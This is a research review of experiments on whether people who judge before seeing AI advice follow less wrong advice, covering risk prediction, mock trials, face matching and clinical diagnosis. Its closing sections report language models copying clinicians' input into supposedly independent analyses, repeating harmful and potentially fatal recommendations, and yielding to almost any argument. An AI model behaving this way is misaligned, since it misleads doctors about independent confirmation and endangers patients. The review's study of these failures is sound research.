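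Her post is a general caution and doesn't dispute the data. She also says that a simple interruption may well do more than the alternatives, and that if it does, researchers should say so instead of crediting a new kind of explanation. One reader replied that interrupting yourself is harder than it sounds, and recalled driving to work for 45 minutes without paying attention to anything. Another thought that stopping to think might be necessary for a better decision but would rarely be sufficient.

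The 2021 results partly fit the caution. Forcing had a fairly large effect on finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (0.66 standard deviations), but almost none over all cases (0.03). The experiment didn't find better decisions overall, though a reader who knows only that forcing reduces overreliance would probably expect them.

A comment under the post suggests using the effect of a forcing function as a baseline for more elaborate aids to beat, since it estimates how much people improve just by being attentive. Buçinca and colleagues make a related point about the many studies that ask participants to predict an AI's answer. This task makes participants examine the AI's explanations closely, so the studies may make explanations look more useful than they are to someone busy making a decision.

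By the same standard, an experiment showing that the first judgment itself helps would have to compare deciding first with an equally long delay and include enough people to detect a modest difference. The 30-second wait in the first test was close to a pure pause, since people didn't have to do anything, and the test found no significant difference between waiting and deciding first.

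## Do people follow less wrong advice if they decide first?

Experiments have produced mixed results, and the most recent ones give little support to the idea that people follow less wrong advice if they decide first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that in earlier work, people who decided first relied less on wrong recommendations, but it also cites an experiment that found no significant difference in accuracy between deciding first and seeing the advice straight away. In two studies from 2026, people who decided first agreed with wrong advice more often than people who saw it straight away. All the experiments compared here used lay participants.

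### Predicting risk

The largest experiment is also the most favourable to deciding first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Another 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant read short profiles of 40 people and answered in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%.

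The advice came from statistical models that Green and Chen trained on real court and loan records. The models were only moderately good. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the pretrial model rated the first riskier about 66% of the time. The figure for loans was 71%, and guessing would give 50%.

One group worked without advice, and another saw the model's prediction beside each profile. Three more groups also saw the prediction: one had an answer form already set to it, one got an explanation, and one was shown the true outcome after each answer. The last group gave their own estimate, saw the model's, and estimated again.

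Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2, which depended on the score

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if he repays. Someone who predicts 50% scores 0.75 either way. Someone who predicts 0% scores 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if he defaults. The people who decided first had the best average scores in both settings.

Participants who scored better after deciding first did not necessarily follow less bad advice. In the pretrial setting, the model scored 0.803 on average and the participants 0.768, so a workflow that moved people closer to the model would tend to raise their scores. Spillner and colleagues suggest that this may be why deciding first improved performance in earlier studies. It would also fit Green and Chen's finding that participants in every condition, including those who decided first, were unable to judge how accurate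 they or the model were and did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed.

Researchers can't directly count wrong advice in this task either. If the model gives a defendant a 40% risk and he then misses his court date, the prediction was too low, but 40% may still have been the best estimate based on what anyone knew about him.

### Judging defendants

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people comply less with a system's wrong advice if they make their own judgment first. The advice was plainly right or wrong. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prison inmates in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials confirm or modify RisCanvi's rating without first recording their own judgment, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

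In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

Both groups did the same two tasks in opposite orders. The advice-first group confirmed or modified the AI's rating, then gave a judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The judgment-first group gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. Both groups could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

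In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the judgment-first group agreed with the witnesses before seeing the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group after seeing it. Only the advice-first group had seen the wrong advice at that point, so this large difference shows that wrong advice does harm, but not whether deciding first protects people from it.

Deciding first gave only weak protection against wrong advice. After the judgment-first group saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. The advice-first group scored 34.2% on the same task of confirming or modifying the rating, which was not significantly lower (p = 0.256). In their final answers, the judgment-first group was 43.2% accurate and the advice-first group was 36.8% accurate, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

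Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating. The published counts show what the others did when the rating was on the screen.

| Answer with the wrong rating on the screen | Judgment first (74 people) | Advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the witnesses | 32 | 26 |
| Agreed with the AI | 10 | 15 |
| Chose "medium" | 32 | 35 |

Wrong advice mostly pushed people to the middle of the scale. Counting only the cases where people ended with the AI's answer would have missed most of the harm and left too few cases (10 and 15) to tell whether deciding first made a difference.

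Seeing a correct AI rating raised accuracy about as much as seeing a wrong one lowered it. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the advice-first group judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of the judgment-first group before they saw the advice. Agudo and colleagues don't compare the groups' final answers in these cases, so we can't tell whether deciding first raised or lowered accuracy overall.

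In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements and had people judge guilt on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100. In the cases with wrong ratings, the judgment-first group put innocent-looking defendants at 18.1 on average before seeing the AI's rating, while the advice-first group put them at 28.2 after seeing it. For guilty-looking defendants, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. So a wrong rating shifted people's judgments by 9 or 10 points, even in cases they could easily have judged alone.

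The advantage of judging first disappeared again once both groups had seen the AI's rating. When they confirmed or modified it, 31.3% of the judgment-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong. This is a strict test, because someone with a 68% chance of being right on each case would get all three right only 31% of the time. In the judgment-first group, 21.1% accepted at least one wrong rating, compared with 24.2% in the advice-first group. Neither difference was significant.

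Correct ratings made little difference this time, and Agudo and colleagues infer that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem. But the witness statements were so clear that people's judgments were already near the correct end of the scale, which left little room for a correct rating to improve them and plenty for a wrong one to make them worse.

### An increase in overreliance

Spillner and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, with 152 people in a one-step workflow and 146 in a two-step workflow. Participants imagined they worked in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 second-year students, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was right for 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. Half of the participants in each workflow also saw the three facts that best supported its prediction.

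The people who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice. Final accuracy was 73% across both workflows, the same as the AI's.

Deciding first significantly increased overreliance, with or without explanations. Spillner and colleagues count every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. The odds of such a match were about 1.6 times as high for people who had decided first (coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). Agreement over all 15 cases also rose slightly, but the increase was only marginally significant (coefficient 0.18, p = 0.06).

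We can turn these coefficients into approximate percentages. Participants agreed with the AI in 73.3% of cases and were right in 73%. Since four of the 15 predictions were wrong, they must have agreed with about half of the wrong predictions and about 82% of the right ones. Near 50%, a coefficient of 0.46 is a difference of about 11 percentage points, so the two-step group agreed with roughly 56% of the wrong predictions and the one-step group with roughly 44%. That difference would account for most of the overall rise in agreement, so agreement with right predictions must have changed little. By this estimate, deciding first lowered final accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

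The results and the conclusion both report that overreliance increased with the 2-step setup. The abstract reports only "no evidence that a 2-step setup reduces overreliance", which would also be true if the setup had made no difference.

The milder wording may be wise, because everyone saw the same four wrong predictions. The nearly 1,200 decisions therefore come from many people but concern only four students. The statistical model allows for some cases attracting more agreement than others, but it treats the effect of deciding first as the same in each. If one of the four profiles happened to make the AI's answer look especially convincing on a second look, that case alone could produce much of the result, even with a low p-value.

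The participants also had little reason to try hard. They received a flat £3, did not learn after each case whether they had been right, and knew that no real student depended on their answer. But people who had already spent time on a first judgment were more open to the AI's suggestion, and Spillner and colleagues point out that careless participants should have done the opposite. To save effort, they would have accepted whatever the AI predicted in the one-step workflow and kept their first answer in the two-step workflow.

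It is unclear why the two-step group was more open. They didn't generally report more trust in the AI. Among people who saw explanations, the two-step group trusted it somewhat more than the one-step group (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale), but among those who saw none, the two-step group trusted it slightly less (3.20 against 3.25). Overreliance rose in both cases. Stated trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (r = 0.25), so a designer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the increase in overreliance.

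Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step workflow to study how people's intuitions complement an AI's predictions, and say that a one-step workflow might suit the finished product better. The case for cognitive forcing is nearly the opposite. Results from four wrong predictions are weak evidence for their suggestion, but they do count against the assumption that asking for a first judgment can't do harm.

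### Advice only when the AI disagrees

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked participants in Germany whether both photographs in a pair showed the same man. The advice came from a more accurate AI, a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often, and the best 10% earned a bonus. In each of three experiments, everyone judged blocks of 40 pairs and saw the advice straight away in some blocks but not in others.

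The last experiment comes closest to testing the effect of deciding first. Its 86 participants judged one block without advice, one with the AI's advice on the screen from the start, and one with conditional advice. In the conditional block, they judged first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and then decided again. They were right 93.17% of the time with conditional advice, which was slightly better than the AI alone. This was not significantly different from their accuracy when the advice was on the screen from the start, which works out at 92.3%. Participants were significantly more accurate with either kind of advice than with none.

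As a share of all decisions in this experiment, rejections of right advice fell from 5.58% in the one-step block to 4.01% in the conditional block, and acceptances of wrong advice fell from 2.12% to 0.9%. Kokje and colleagues report that both reductions were significant, so the conditional block looks better on both measures. They conclude in the abstract that delaying advice can reduce overreliance "but at the cost of underreliance on correct advice". The published proportions don't support the second part of that conclusion.

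But the 0.9% counts only decisions in which a participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. In another 1.92% of decisions, the participant's first judgment was the same mistake the AI made, so no advice appeared and the participant moved on to the next pair. Adding these cases brings the total to 2.82%, compared with 2.12% in the one-step block. People therefore agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they decided first, as in the student experiment.

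The next table, calculated from the proportions that Kokje and colleagues report, divides the cases by whether the AI was right. The first column shows how people did in the conditional block before they saw any advice.

| Share of right answers | First judgments, before advice | One-step workflow | Conditional advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 89.4% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| AI wrong | 74.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
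| All cases | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Conditional advice had more influence than advice shown from the start, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, conditional advice raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the first judgments, compared with 4.6 points in the one-step workflow. When the AI was wrong, conditional advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than 3 in the one-step workflow. This may be because advice that appears only when it contradicts people's judgment is harder to ignore than advice that is always on the screen.

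People did 9.3 points worse with conditional advice in the 7.5% of cases where the AI was wrong and 1.7 points better in the rest, for a net gain of 0.9 points, which may be due to chance. If these differences stayed the same, conditional advice would be worse overall with an AI that was right less than about 85% of the time.

Kokje and colleagues also say that people were less likely to follow advice when it contradicted their first judgment. Participants switched in 43.6% of the disagreements, while in the one-step block they agreed with about 89% of the advice. These figures are not comparable, because the first leaves out cases in which the participant's first judgment already matched the AI's. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was higher with conditional advice when those cases are included.

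When the participants saw that they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59.2% of the time if it was right and 16.1% of the time if it was wrong. They told right advice from wrong much better than participants in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, where the two rates were almost equal. They also had some sense of when they were making a mistake, since they were more confident when they correctly rejected advice than when they accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. But they were no more confident when they switched to a right answer than when they made a mistake.

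In 66 of the 97 cases where people in this experiment ended with the AI's wrong answer, they had already chosen that answer themselves, so these were not really failures to resist wrong advice. A two-step workflow that always shows the advice would probably have helped little in those cases.

### Advice on request in face matching

In Kokje and colleagues' other two experiments, participants decided whether they needed help. In the first, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy in the one-step workflow. People were somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not significantly so. They were slightly less accurate when it was right (p = 0.049), because they often didn't ask for advice that would have helped, so the abstract's warning about underreliance applies to this experiment.

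People who asked for the advice tended to follow it. They were more accurate than people who saw the advice automatically when the AI was right, but no better at rejecting the advice when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked when they were unsure, which would make them poor judges of the advice.

In the second experiment, the 77 participants always saw the AI's answer on whether the faces matched. Some blocks also showed a similarity score from the start, and others showed it only on request. People asked for the score in 12.6% of cases, and more often when the AI's answer was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). This suggests they asked when they doubted the answer. They then followed the advice less often, which significantly reduced their accuracy when the advice was right and didn't significantly improve it when the advice was wrong.

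The accuracy results don't support the abstract's claim that scores on request reduced overreliance. The comparison also depends on which pairs people chose to ask about. If they chose the hardest ones, they would have done worse on them even if the score had no effect.

### When the advice is always right

*The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Georgia, found a clear disadvantage to deciding first. It studied conservatism bias, the tendency to update beliefs too little in response to evidence. People with this bias give estimates that are too close to the middle, such as 60% for a company with an 80% chance of success.

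In the experiment, 183 people on Mechanical Turk practised on 18 start-up companies and then estimated other start-ups' chances of success from four ratings, such as the strength of their leadership. They read that the AI was 80% accurate, but its advice was always the true probability. People who saw the advice together with the ratings were off by 12.7 percentage points on average. People who estimated first and revised after seeing the advice were off by 18.6 points, which was significantly worse than that group but not significantly better than the 20.7 points of people who had no advice.

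Joaquin's explanation is that the people who estimated first anchored on their own number. This is another case of egocentric discounting, and it made their final answers much less accurate because the advice was perfect. Since the advice was never wrong, the experiment doesn't test whether deciding first protects people from wrong advice. It measures only the harm of deciding first when the advice is right, and no designer will ever have an AI that is always right.

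By contrast, *Thinking Twice* (2026) found in an experiment with 130 people that those who attempted a task before using a generative AI did better than both those who had its help from the start and those who worked alone. They also made more use of prompts afterwards. As with the scores in the risk experiment, their better performance could come from rejecting more of the AI's mistakes or from making better use of its right answers.

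### The results side by side

The table compares people who decided first, or had to ask for advice, with people who saw it from the start. Where two figures appear, the one for deciding first comes first.

| Experiment and task | AI accuracy | Comparison | When advice was right | When advice was wrong | Net accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, risk of default or of breaking release terms | Ranks 71% (loans) or 66% (release) of pairs correctly | Two-step with five other conditions | Not separable | Not separable | Best of six conditions |
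| Agudo and colleagues, three defendants | 2 of 3 | Own judgment before or after the AI's rating | Final answers not compared | 43.2% and 34.2% right, not significant | Unknown |
| Agudo and colleagues, nine defendants | 6 of 9 | Own judgment before or after the AI's rating | Final answers not compared | 31.3% and 29.5% right in all three cases, not significant | Unknown |
| Spillner and colleagues, student dropout | 73% | Two-step with one-step | Little change (estimated) | About 11 points more agreement (estimated) | About 2 points lower (estimated) |
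| Kokje and colleagues, face matching | 92.5% | Advice on request with one-step | Slightly less accurate | More accurate, not significant | No significant difference |
| Kokje and colleagues, face matching | 92.5% | Conditional advice with one-step | 95.7% and 94.0% right | 62.4% and 71.7% right | 93.2% and 92.3%, not significant |
| Joaquin, success of start-ups | Always right | Two-step with one-step | Average error of 18.6 and 12.7 points | No wrong advice | Less accurate |

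### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In the face-matching experiment, deciding first cuts overreliance by more than half if we count only switches in the conditional block, but raises it by a third if we count every match with wrong advice. In the courtroom experiments, the people who did much better hadn't yet seen the advice. When we compare final answers and count all matches, none of the experiments in the table shows that people who decided first agreed with wrong advice significantly less often. Buçinca and colleagues did find a significant drop by that count, but for three forcing functions combined.

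The studies also differ in their comparison groups. Everyone who received advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment could see an explanation, so deciding first may mainly counter the false assurance that explanations give. The student experiment is evidence against this, because overreliance rose whether or not people saw explanations. In the courtroom experiments, even the advice-first group had to give their own judgment afterwards, with the rating no longer on the screen. Officials who only click "confirm" never give their own judgment, so the experiments may understate how much deciding first would change their work.

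As in the loan example, the AI's accuracy relative to its users' also matters. The face-recognition model was right more often than the participants' first judgments (92.5% against 88.3%), so being more open to its advice could improve their accuracy. The student-dropout AI was also more accurate than its users (73% against 67%), but there the additional agreement seems to have been almost entirely with wrong advice.

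Skill may explain that contrast. The face matchers were good at the task alone and could often tell which of two conflicting answers was right. People guessing which students would drop out had less to go on when the AI contradicted them. But skill can't be the whole explanation, since wrong ratings also swayed people in courtroom cases meant to be obvious. Experts also aren't necessarily more willing to correct themselves. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, people who had decided first rarely revised their diagnoses when the AI disagreed.

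Differences in pay do not explain the mixed results either. Green and Chen rewarded every accurate prediction and found that deciding first worked best, while Spillner and colleagues paid a flat fee and found that deciding first increased overreliance, which would fit the idea that people need a reason to use their first judgment well. But the face matchers competed for a bonus and still agreed with more of the AI's mistakes when they decided first, and Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance with cognitive forcing even though participants earned almost nothing for a right answer.

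The small number of wrong recommendations is the most serious problem. Each participant saw one or three in the courtroom experiments, four in the student experiment, and three per block in face matching. The 86 face matchers therefore made 258 decisions with wrong advice in each block. Even if we treat these decisions as independent, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Recruiting more people would make the averages more precise, but it would not show whether the effect holds for other mistakes the AI might make. Researchers would need many different wrong recommendations to test that, and an AI as accurate as the face-recognition model rarely makes them.

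## What happens when clinicians decide first?

Clinicians know far more about the cases they judge than the lay participants in the experiments so far, so they might make better use of a first judgment. The evidence for this is weak. In two imaging studies, specialists who decided first were no more accurate than specialists who saw the AI's output straight away, and may have been slightly less accurate. In a randomized trial with a chatbot, overall scores did not clearly differ between the two orders, but the AI often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it gave its opinion second.

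### Veterinary radiologists

An early test with experts, *Who Goes First?*, compared the two workflows among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists had this information from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to see the AI's output, and could then revise their answers.

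The final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. The gap looks small because most findings were absent from most dogs, and people and the AI usually agreed that they were absent. When the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. Almost all of this difference came from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%.

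The radiologists in the two-step group changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, and revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. By comparison, the lay participants in the student-dropout experiment switched in 35% of disagreements. Because the radiologists so rarely changed their answers, the experiment came close to comparing radiologists who had an AI with radiologists who had none.

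The AI was right about 94% of findings, the one-step group about 91% and the two-step group about 90%. The difference between the groups was not significant. Overall accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The correct answer was also defined by a majority vote among 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many X-rays on which those radiologists disagreed.

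The next table therefore covers only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

| Share of right answers | One-step workflow | Two-step workflow |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first lowered accuracy by 2 points where the AI was right and raised it by 4 where it was wrong. With standard errors of roughly 1.4 and 4.5 points, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first lowered accuracy across all these findings by about 1.6 points, assuming that the AI was right about 94% of them, as it was overall. At that rate, accuracy would have to rise by almost 16 points where the AI was wrong to offset each point lost where it was right.

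For each finding, the radiologists also said whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, the one-step group wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases and the two-step group in 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreement with the AI is a sensible reason to consult someone, and the radiologists who decided before seeing its advice seem to have treated disagreement as less of a warning. But the evidence is thin, because the standard errors are between 3 and 7 percentage points and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

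Deciding first took about the same time, with an average of 191 seconds per X-ray in the two-step group and 189 in the one-step group. Yet the two-step group rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group, and found it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36%. People who have just finished a diagnosis may experience the advice as an interruption.

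The groups had only eight and eleven radiologists, so a few unusually stubborn or careful ones could have produced much of the difference between them. The researchers balanced the groups for years of experience, but the one-step group never worked without the AI, so nobody knows whether the groups were equally skilled.

### Breast ultrasound

In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) had three radiologists who specialized in breast imaging try both workflows. The radiologists estimated how likely each of 500 lesions was to be malignant, then saw an AI's assessment of that lesion and estimated again. Four weeks later they judged 450 of the lesions again, this time with the AI's assessment on the screen from the start.

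The table shows how often each radiologist gave a malignant lesion a higher estimate than a benign one. Guessing would give 50%, and the AI alone scored 86%.

| Radiologist | No AI | Two-step workflow | One-step workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| Second | 75% | 77% | 83% |
| Third | 73% | 79% | 80% |

On average, the AI's assessment raised the score by about 3 points in the two-step workflow and 7 in the one-step workflow. All three radiologists improved significantly in the one-step workflow, and none did in the two-step workflow. But Barinov and colleagues compared each workflow with unaided reading and did not report a test of one against the other. For the third radiologist, the two workflows gave almost the same result.

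The order of the sessions is a more serious weakness. Everyone used the two-step workflow first, so when they started the one-step workflow they had already seen the lesions and the AI's assessments and had practised with the tool on hundreds of cases. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the tool.

Earlier studies had found little difference between the two orders, but most of them tested programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan. Barinov and colleagues think this difference in task explains why their result was different. A radiologist searching for lesions can check an extra spot the program has marked without giving up anything she has already found. But if she has concluded that a lesion is benign and the program rates it malignant, she has to abandon her conclusion to follow the advice. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment tested only the classification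 of lesions, so it didn't compare the two tasks directly.

### Pathologists and a two-week-old first judgment

Experts don't always hold on to their own estimates so firmly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

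The researchers used a normalized version of the weight of advice:

normalized weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The measure always lies between 0 and 1, which removes the extreme values that the usual formula can produce. Its mean was 0.51 overall, and it was significantly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48).

These figures can't be compared with the lower mean of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across older experiments, because they were calculated with a different formula. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI says 60%, and her second estimate is 30%. The usual formula gives −0.5 because she moved away from the advice, while the normalized formula ignores direction and gives 0.25. The two-week gap makes such cases more likely, because two estimates of the same image can differ even without advice.

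Rosbach and colleagues also modelled the final estimates as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, which does take direction into account. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight may still partly reflect what the pathologist saw on her second look at the image, because a fresh look and the AI's estimate both tend to be close to the true percentage.

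A weight near one half is appropriate for an advisor who is independent and equally accurate, although Rosbach and colleagues call the AI's influence anchoring. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts' unaided estimates were worse under time pressure, so it made some sense for them to rely more on the AI then.

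The results are less favourable when judged by a threshold that matters for treatment. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. The AI can therefore improve the average estimate while doing slightly more harm than good near the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues report the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is the 38 cases as a share of all assessments. The rate would be higher as a share of the cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

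The second round was in effect a one-step workflow, because the experts saw the image and the advice together without first recording a new answer. They were far more open to the AI's advice than the veterinary radiologists who had just recorded a diagnosis. Commitment to a recent answer could explain this difference, but the tasks differ too much to prove that it does.

### A trial with a customized chatbot

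*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. The trial involved 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

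One group of 27 doctors pasted the case into the chatbot and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using the usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the chatbot's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Two physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded each case on a 19-point scale. Diagnostic accuracy in this trial is the share of those points earned, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that doctors found the right diagnosis in 85% of cases.

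The average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with the usual resources alone. The table shows the differences after adjusting for the case and the doctor.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, against usual resources | 9.9 | 4.7 to 15 |
| AI second, against usual resources | 6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI first, against AI second | 3.0 | −1.7 to 7.6 |

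Both groups did better with the AI, and the two orders did not differ significantly. Order may still matter, because Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and the interval includes an advantage of more than 7 points for seeing the AI first.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would matter most to a patient. They scored 8.9 points more than doctors who decided first (interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary results, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory. Among the doctors who decided first, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

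The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that decided first, not from a separate group without AI. Those doctors knew they would get help and a chance to revise, so they may have put less effort into their first answers than they would have put into final ones. If so, the figure understates what they could do alone, and the trial overstates the benefit of the AI.

Neither group did significantly better than the chatbot alone. The chatbot's score is 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. A written case suits a chatbot because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

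The two groups differed in more than the order of opinions. The chatbot also wrote a synthesis that listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Doctors who decided first saw this immediately after the AI's recommendations, except in the 10% of their cases where the chatbot left it out. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendations first could ask for it afterwards. Both groups could also discuss the case with the chatbot, but a third of the doctors who decided first never did, compared with 11% of the others.

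No group received the AI's analysis without the synthesis, so the trial can't show how much the synthesis helped. Everett and colleagues argue that it helped because doctors in an earlier trial with the same cases did not do significantly better with a standard chatbot. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. Doctors in the earlier trial also had to work out how to use the chatbot themselves, while everyone in the new trial watched a demonstration.

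### An advisor that has seen the first judgment

In this trial the AI's advice differed between workflows, whereas in most experiments on deciding first it stays the same. The chatbot had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but its input already included that answer.

To see whether this mattered, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, all based on two of the patients, and counted how often the chatbot's supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses. When the chatbot had seen those diagnoses, its list included all three in 48% of cases. As a baseline, they compared the same doctors' answers with lists from the other group, which the chatbot had written without seeing any doctor's opinion. Those lists included all three diagnoses only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

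The sample is small, but a gap of 48% to 3% is too large to be due to chance. Because of this gap, the trial didn't isolate the effect of forming an opinion before seeing advice. Doctors who decided first got advice that was more like their own answers, which could be part of the reason they scored lower on diagnoses and next steps.

An AI that sometimes copies a doctor's answer will contradict her less often when she is wrong, and its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and an independent AI is right 85% of the time, whether or not she is. The AI will contradict her in about 21 of her 25 mistakes, and when the two agree, they will be right 94% of the time. Now suppose the AI repeats her answer in a random half of the cases and judges the rest independently. It will contradict her in only about 11 of her mistakes,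 and when they agree, they will be right 83% of the time. If she thinks the AI is always independent, she will be much too confident when it agrees with her.

Reif and colleagues raised the same concern about human advisors. A second opinion is independent only if the advisor hasn't seen the first. The doctor can still decide first, as long as she doesn't show the AI her answer until it has given its own. A few participants in the trial did something like this by accident when they broke the instructions and pasted in only the case.

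### Repeating harmful recommendations

If the AI repeats what the doctor proposes, it may repeat her mistakes. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each configuration analysed each case 20 times under three conditions: alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with misleading input that proposed next steps an inexperienced doctor might choose and left out the correct diagnosis. As in the trial, the models were told to make their own analysis.

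Giving the models the expert's input raised the rate at which they listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain is copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The misleading input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

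Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate how much harm each misleading next step could do to a patient. Of the steps that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 attempts, GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with its high setting repeated 11%. These figures probably include some steps that a model would have suggested anyway. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34 points compared with its unaided answers, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly rose.

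Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Copying is harder for a doctor to notice than being told she is right, because the diagnosis from her own notes appears in the chatbot's "independent" analysis.

A simulated doctor also argued with the models, making the case for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible but wrong alternative when it had chosen correctly. This produced two switch rates like those used for human judges.

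| Model | Switched when wrong and the doctor was right | Switched when right and the doctor was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86% | 46% | 41 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26% | 6% | 20 |
| Qwen3, no extra reasoning | 94% | 75% | 19 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 5 |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument. More reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and the gap between how often they were misled and how often they were corrected shrank. They became less discerning by the standard used earlier for human judges. The comparison isn't exact, because the cases a model still gets wrong after more reasoning may be the hardest to correct.

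For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for the AI's diagnoses before giving it their own. They also tested having the doctor begin her input by saying she was not confident in her reasoning. With this statement, GPT-5 regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. Finally, they ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5%, but it kept only 73% of the helpful steps that the expert had proposed.

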